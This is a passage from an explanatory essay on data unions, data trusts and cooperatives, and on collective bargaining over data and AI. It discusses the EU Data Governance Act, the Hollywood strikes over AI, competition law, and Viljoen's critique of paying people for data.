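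Forcing platforms to share their data reduces the leader's advantage, but each platform can then wait for the other to collect it. Investment falls, and the platforms may end up with less data than before. Investment falls in the same way if users own the data and sell them to both platforms. This makes consumer control look worse than in Jones and Tonetti's model, where every sale generates data as a by-product. If platforms own the data, the stronger one buys from the weaker and competition declines.

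Cong and Mayer compare one platform with two, though they don't model the break-up of an existing company. A monopolist invests more in data than two equal competitors would, but users are worse off because it keeps the benefit. A break-up could therefore help users if it created real competitors, though it would reduce quality somewhat. A union could recover part of the lost quality by encouraging people to share data. If the monopolist stayed whole, a union could bargain for part of its gains.

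The union can't do harm in this model, because it knows what users want, cares only about them and can always choose to do nothing. The model assumes that every user is a member, although Cong and Mayer also find conditions under which users would join voluntarily. A revised version, *Data Union and Regulation in a Data Economy*, keeps their conclusion. The model shows what users could gain by coordinating, but real unions have to recruit members, and their leaders can make mistakes or serve themselves.

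### Unions, trusts, cooperatives and intermediaries

The EU's Data Governance Act has applied since September 2023. It regulates data intermediaries, which connect people or companies that have data with those that want to use it. An intermediary may not use the data for its own purposes, and one that serves individuals must act in their best interests. Data cooperatives count as intermediaries under the act and are expected to negotiate terms before their members consent. But the act treats GDPR rights as personal, so a cooperative can't waive them on a member's behalf.

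| Body | Whom it represents | What it can enforce |
|---|---|---|
| **Data union** | People who join | Contracts it has signed, but no company has to negotiate |
| **Data trust** | The beneficiaries named when it is set up | Its licences, while beneficiaries can sue trustees who neglect their interests |
| **Data cooperative** | Its members, usually with one vote each | Its own rules for data it holds, and contracts with users of the data |
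| **Intermediary under the EU act** | Its customers, who may include the companies seeking data | Its contracts, while regulators can penalise it if it isn't neutral |
| **Trade union** | Employees, sometimes including non-members | Collective agreements, backed by a right to strike |

The main difference is between trade unions and the other organisations. Marciniak (2026) points out in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* that the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights covers collective bargaining and fair working conditions. Those rights belong to workers, so although Ana has a fundamental right to the protection of her personal data, she has no right to make the map company meet her representatives.

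Only a few dozen organisations across the EU had registered as intermediaries by 2025. The Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal would make registration voluntary.

### What happened to real organisations

In May 2018 activists in Amsterdam launched the Datavakbond, or "data labour union", and hoped to elect leaders to negotiate with Facebook and Google. According to The Star's *Facebook users unite! ‘Data Labour Union’ launches in Netherlands* (2018), the union's possible demands included payment, more information about how the companies used data, and a direct channel for complaints. Netkwesties' *Collective representation with first data labor union* questioned whether the companies had anything to fear, because the "Bye Bye Facebook" campaign by the television host Arjen Lubach had just failed. The union isn't known to have reached an agreement with either company, and there is no public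 figure for its membership.

Dutch users did better in court. About 190,000 people signed up to a claim against Facebook by the consumer association Consumentenbond and a privacy foundation. In 2023 an Amsterdam court ruled that the company had used Dutch users' data unlawfully for almost ten years. The same year, Worker Info Exchange, a British group that helps drivers obtain their data, won an appeal in Amsterdam that required Uber to explain some of its automated decisions. Both groups could ask a judge to enforce existing rights, although neither could withhold data that mattered to the company.

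Data cooperatives have mostly stayed small. Members of the Swiss health data cooperative MIDATA choose which research projects may use their data, but MIDATA doesn't pay them. Several thousand people took part in its pollen allergy study. In the United States, the Driver's Seat cooperative pooled ride-hailing drivers' records to show them what they really earned. Cong and Mayer caution that a small group of users typically runs such pools and may not represent everyone's interests.

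Users have also protested without a permanent organisation. *Why Facebook users' "strikes" don't work (and how can we fix them)?* (2018), on the sociologist Antonio Casilli's website, describes a users' strike in 2009 against the terms of the Spanish social network Tuenti and a revolt on Reddit in 2015 over the dismissal of an employee. The organisers of a 2018 Facebook strike demanded monthly audits, an independent investigation of data breaches and a minimum age of 16.

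In 2023 moderators closed thousands of Reddit communities for at least two days to protest new charges for third-party apps. Reddit kept the charges and threatened to replace moderators who kept their communities closed. In 2024, when the programming site Stack Overflow agreed to supply OpenAI with its content, some users deleted their answers in protest. The site restored the answers and suspended some of their accounts, because contributors had granted it a licence they couldn't withdraw.

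A data strike is more effective when it also stops paid work. *Data Strikes Against Data Coloniality* (Dutra and Pereira, 2024) treats the "breque dos apps", a 2020 strike by Brazilian app couriers, as a data strike. Couriers who log off stop providing both data and deliveries. The company can keep using data it has already collected, but it needs couriers to deliver new orders.

### Writers, actors and journalists

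Hollywood's unions already existed when they began bargaining over AI. American screenwriters went on strike for 148 days in 2023. The resulting three-year contract barred studios from requiring writers to use AI or treating AI output as a writer's work. It didn't settle whether studios could train AI on existing scripts, and the union reserved the right to argue that they couldn't.

Film and television actors went on strike the same summer and won rules on digital replicas, which are computer-generated versions of a real performer. A studio must get the actor's consent for a reasonably specific use. If it made the replica with the actor's help and uses it instead of filming them, it must pay for the days the actor would have worked. This comes close to a right over reuse, because consent to one film doesn't cover the next. But the rules protect recognisable performers much better than they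 protect people whose performances help train a model whose output resembles nobody in particular.

American video game performers struck for almost a year and ratified a contract in July 2025 that lets them suspend their consent to new replica material during a strike. Without this rule, a studio could keep producing a striking actor's lines with a replica of the actor's voice. The contract in effect gives performers the right to a data strike, which works because each voice is hard to replace and the studio needs new lines. In December 2025, the British actors' union Equity held a ballot to test opinion, and more than 99% of those who voted said they would refuse digital scanning to get better protection.

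Journalists' unions have gained some control over how publishers use AI, in addition to the share of AI revenue they won at *Le Monde*. The union at the American news site Politico had negotiated a contract requiring advance notice of new AI tools. In 2025 an arbitrator found that Politico had broken the contract in the way it introduced two AI products. A data union would have no such contract to rely on until a company chose to sign one.

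These cases are good evidence for collective bargaining but weaker evidence for data unions. The writers and actors were already indispensable to their employers, and they withheld their work along with any data it produced. Ana has no equivalent work to withhold from the map company.

### Collective bargaining over information

*Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (Vincent, Prewitt and Li, 2025) argues that journalists, researchers and artists need to bargain together even where they have no common employer. Information costs almost nothing to copy, so competition pushes its price towards zero and gives its producers little reason to make more. Copyright, secrecy and public funding have partly solved this problem, as has the effort it takes to read a report and work out what follows from it. AI removes much of that effort, so companies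 can profit from public information faster than its producers can.

Vincent and colleagues expect the gains to go to whoever has the most capital to act on the information. In the extreme case, which they call a "capital singularity", one or a few actors control most of the money, information and market power, and people stop contributing to public knowledge when they see that it mainly benefits those actors. There is some evidence for this last step. María del Rio-Chanona and colleagues estimated that in the six months after ChatGPT's release, activity on Stack Overflow fell by about a quarter relative to similar sites that ChatGPT affected less.

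At present, Vincent and colleagues argue, information is either private or open to everyone, including the companies best placed to exploit it. They propose that trusted bodies hold information for large groups of producers and release it on agreed terms, which could cover later uses and reporting as well as payment. Producers would form joint ventures and block AI developers from getting the same material without a licence. Smaller developers could still have free access under licences that exclude only the market leaders. In a July 2025 submission to the EU, Henderson and Lakoubay (2025), in *EU Data Union Strategy*, apply a similar argument to European policy. (The union in their title is the European Union.)

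The proposal deliberately makes information harder to get, which is a loss because information is nonrival (one person's use leaves no less for others). Vincent and colleagues accept this loss to keep people producing information, and they acknowledge that collective action by labour could itself become a harmful cartel. Their case is strongest for people who would write or research less without payment. It is weaker for data about Ana's trips, since she will drive to work whether or not anyone pays for that data.

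They consider the law perhaps the most basic obstacle. Competition law generally forbids independent sellers to agree on a price or to jointly refuse to sell until they get it. In 1990 the US Supreme Court applied this rule to lawyers in Washington who had refused to take court-appointed cases until their fees rose. Employees are exempt because a 1914 law declares that "the labor of a human being is not a commodity".

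Whether data are labour could therefore matter more for bargaining than for pay. If Ana and other drivers are customers, they can generally boycott the map company. If they are sellers of data who agree on a price, they may look like a cartel, but if they are workers, they might be exempt from antitrust law. In 2022 a US appeals court exempted jockeys in Puerto Rico who had refused to race for the pay on offer, even though they were independent contractors, because the dispute was about pay for their labour. EU guidelines from the same year protect collective bargaining by some self-employed people who work alone. Neither the ruling nor the guidelines clearly cover people who produce data by driving to work.

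Vincent and colleagues want regulators to issue guidance or create a "safe harbor" stating that joint ventures of information producers don't break competition law. Bills in the US Congress between 2018 and 2023 would have given news publishers a temporary exemption to bargain with platforms, but none passed. Permission to bargain doesn't force the other side to negotiate. Australia's 2021 news code went further, because platforms could face compulsory arbitration under it. Google and Meta soon signed deals with publishers, but in 2024 Meta said it wouldn't renew its deals.

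### When data about one person affect others

Even a successful union represents only its members, and companies use members' data to make decisions about other people. Viljoen, who also objects to individual property in data, makes this her main criticism of data wages in *Data as Property?* (2020). US immigration authorities bought access to a database of locations that weather and game apps had collected from millions of phones, and used it to find people to arrest. Paying the phones' owners would not have helped those people, and might have made the sale look more legitimate.

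Viljoen also doubts that contributors would organise. Factory workers could see the conditions they shared, whereas companies design data collection to be painless. Payment would put the most pressure on people who need money, making privacy even more of a privilege. She is less concerned about the cost of making billions of tiny payments, because advertising auctions already handle transactions on that scale.

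She is no more satisfied with individual rights of refusal. These rights don't redistribute money, and they could hinder public health care, housing or a basic income, which may need data from people who would rather not provide any. She thinks people should decide together, through democratic institutions, what data are for. Her examples include Barcelona's scheme to give citizens a say over city data, and census bureaus, which collect data from everyone under strict limits on how the data are used.

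Viljoen notes that people who tagged friends in photos in 2009 couldn't have known that companies working with the police would use such pictures for face recognition in 2018. A union of photographers might have negotiated a good price for the pictures, but the people whom the police later identified would have had no vote in the union.

Supporters of data as labour can answer that bargaining was never meant to replace legislation. Car workers negotiate their wages while parliament sets car safety standards to protect pedestrians. Similarly, a union could bargain over drivers' pay and terms while the law banned certain uses of location data, regardless of who had agreed to them.

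Workers sometimes also refuse work that would harm others. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against a contract to analyse drone footage for the US military, and the company decided not to renew it. Contributors could similarly refuse to supply data for immigration raids. But nothing obliges them to refuse, and a union that depends on licence fees has a reason to supply the data.

Democratic control of data has its own dangers. The immigration authorities in Viljoen's example belong to an elected government, and voters may support the policy the data are used for. A union independent of the state could refuse to supply data to a government as well as to a company, which is a reason to have both unions and democratic control.

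Viljoen leaves room for the labour view. She thinks the legal classification of data may matter less than who governs them, and she accepts that a workers' collective could govern them. German works councils are a partial example. All the employees of a workplace elect the council, whether or not they belong to a union. An employer generally can't introduce technology that monitors staff without the council's agreement, and if they can't agree, a conciliation board decides. The council's say doesn't depend on what anyone's data are worth. A similar council for a map app could include seats for people who never use it but live on the streets where it sends traffic.
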